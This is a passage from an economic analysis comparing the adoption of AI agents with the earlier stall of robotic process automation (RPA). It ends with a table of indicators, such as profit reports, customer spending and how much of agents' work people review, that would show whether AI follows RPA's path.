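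However, RPA stalled largely because firms ran out of suitable procedures, whereas each new model makes more work suitable for AI. The last survey closed in June 2026, before many firms could have put that year's best agents into regular use. The J-curve also fits AI better than RPA, because at least a quarter of McKinsey's respondents say they are redesigning their work, which could lower profits now and raise them later. But supporters of the J-curve argument can always say that the gains are still coming, a weakness it shares with David's comparison with electricity.

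So far, RPA's history is a better guide to how slowly firms turn automation into profit than to how much work AI will eventually do. Several things people can measure in the next two or three years would strengthen or weaken that judgement.

| What to watch | If AI is following RPA | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Firms reporting an effect on profit | Stay near 37 percent while models keep improving | Rise clearly, and the 6 percent with large gains grows too |
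| Spending by customers who started small | Levels off after a few uses, as it did for UiPath | Keeps growing as firms find new uses |
| Software releases and downloads | Keep lagging far behind coding activity | Start to catch up |
| Checking of agents' work | People review nearly every result | People review a small sample |
| Jobs at outsourcing firms | Keep growing, or shrink only in a few contracts | Fall while clients get the same amount of work done |

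Share prices would be much weaker evidence. Railway and internet shares crashed before those technologies transformed the economy, and UiPath's crashed while its sales were growing. Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects could also come true whether or not the AI boom repeats the pattern, because firms that try many cheap experiments should expect to abandon a lot of them.
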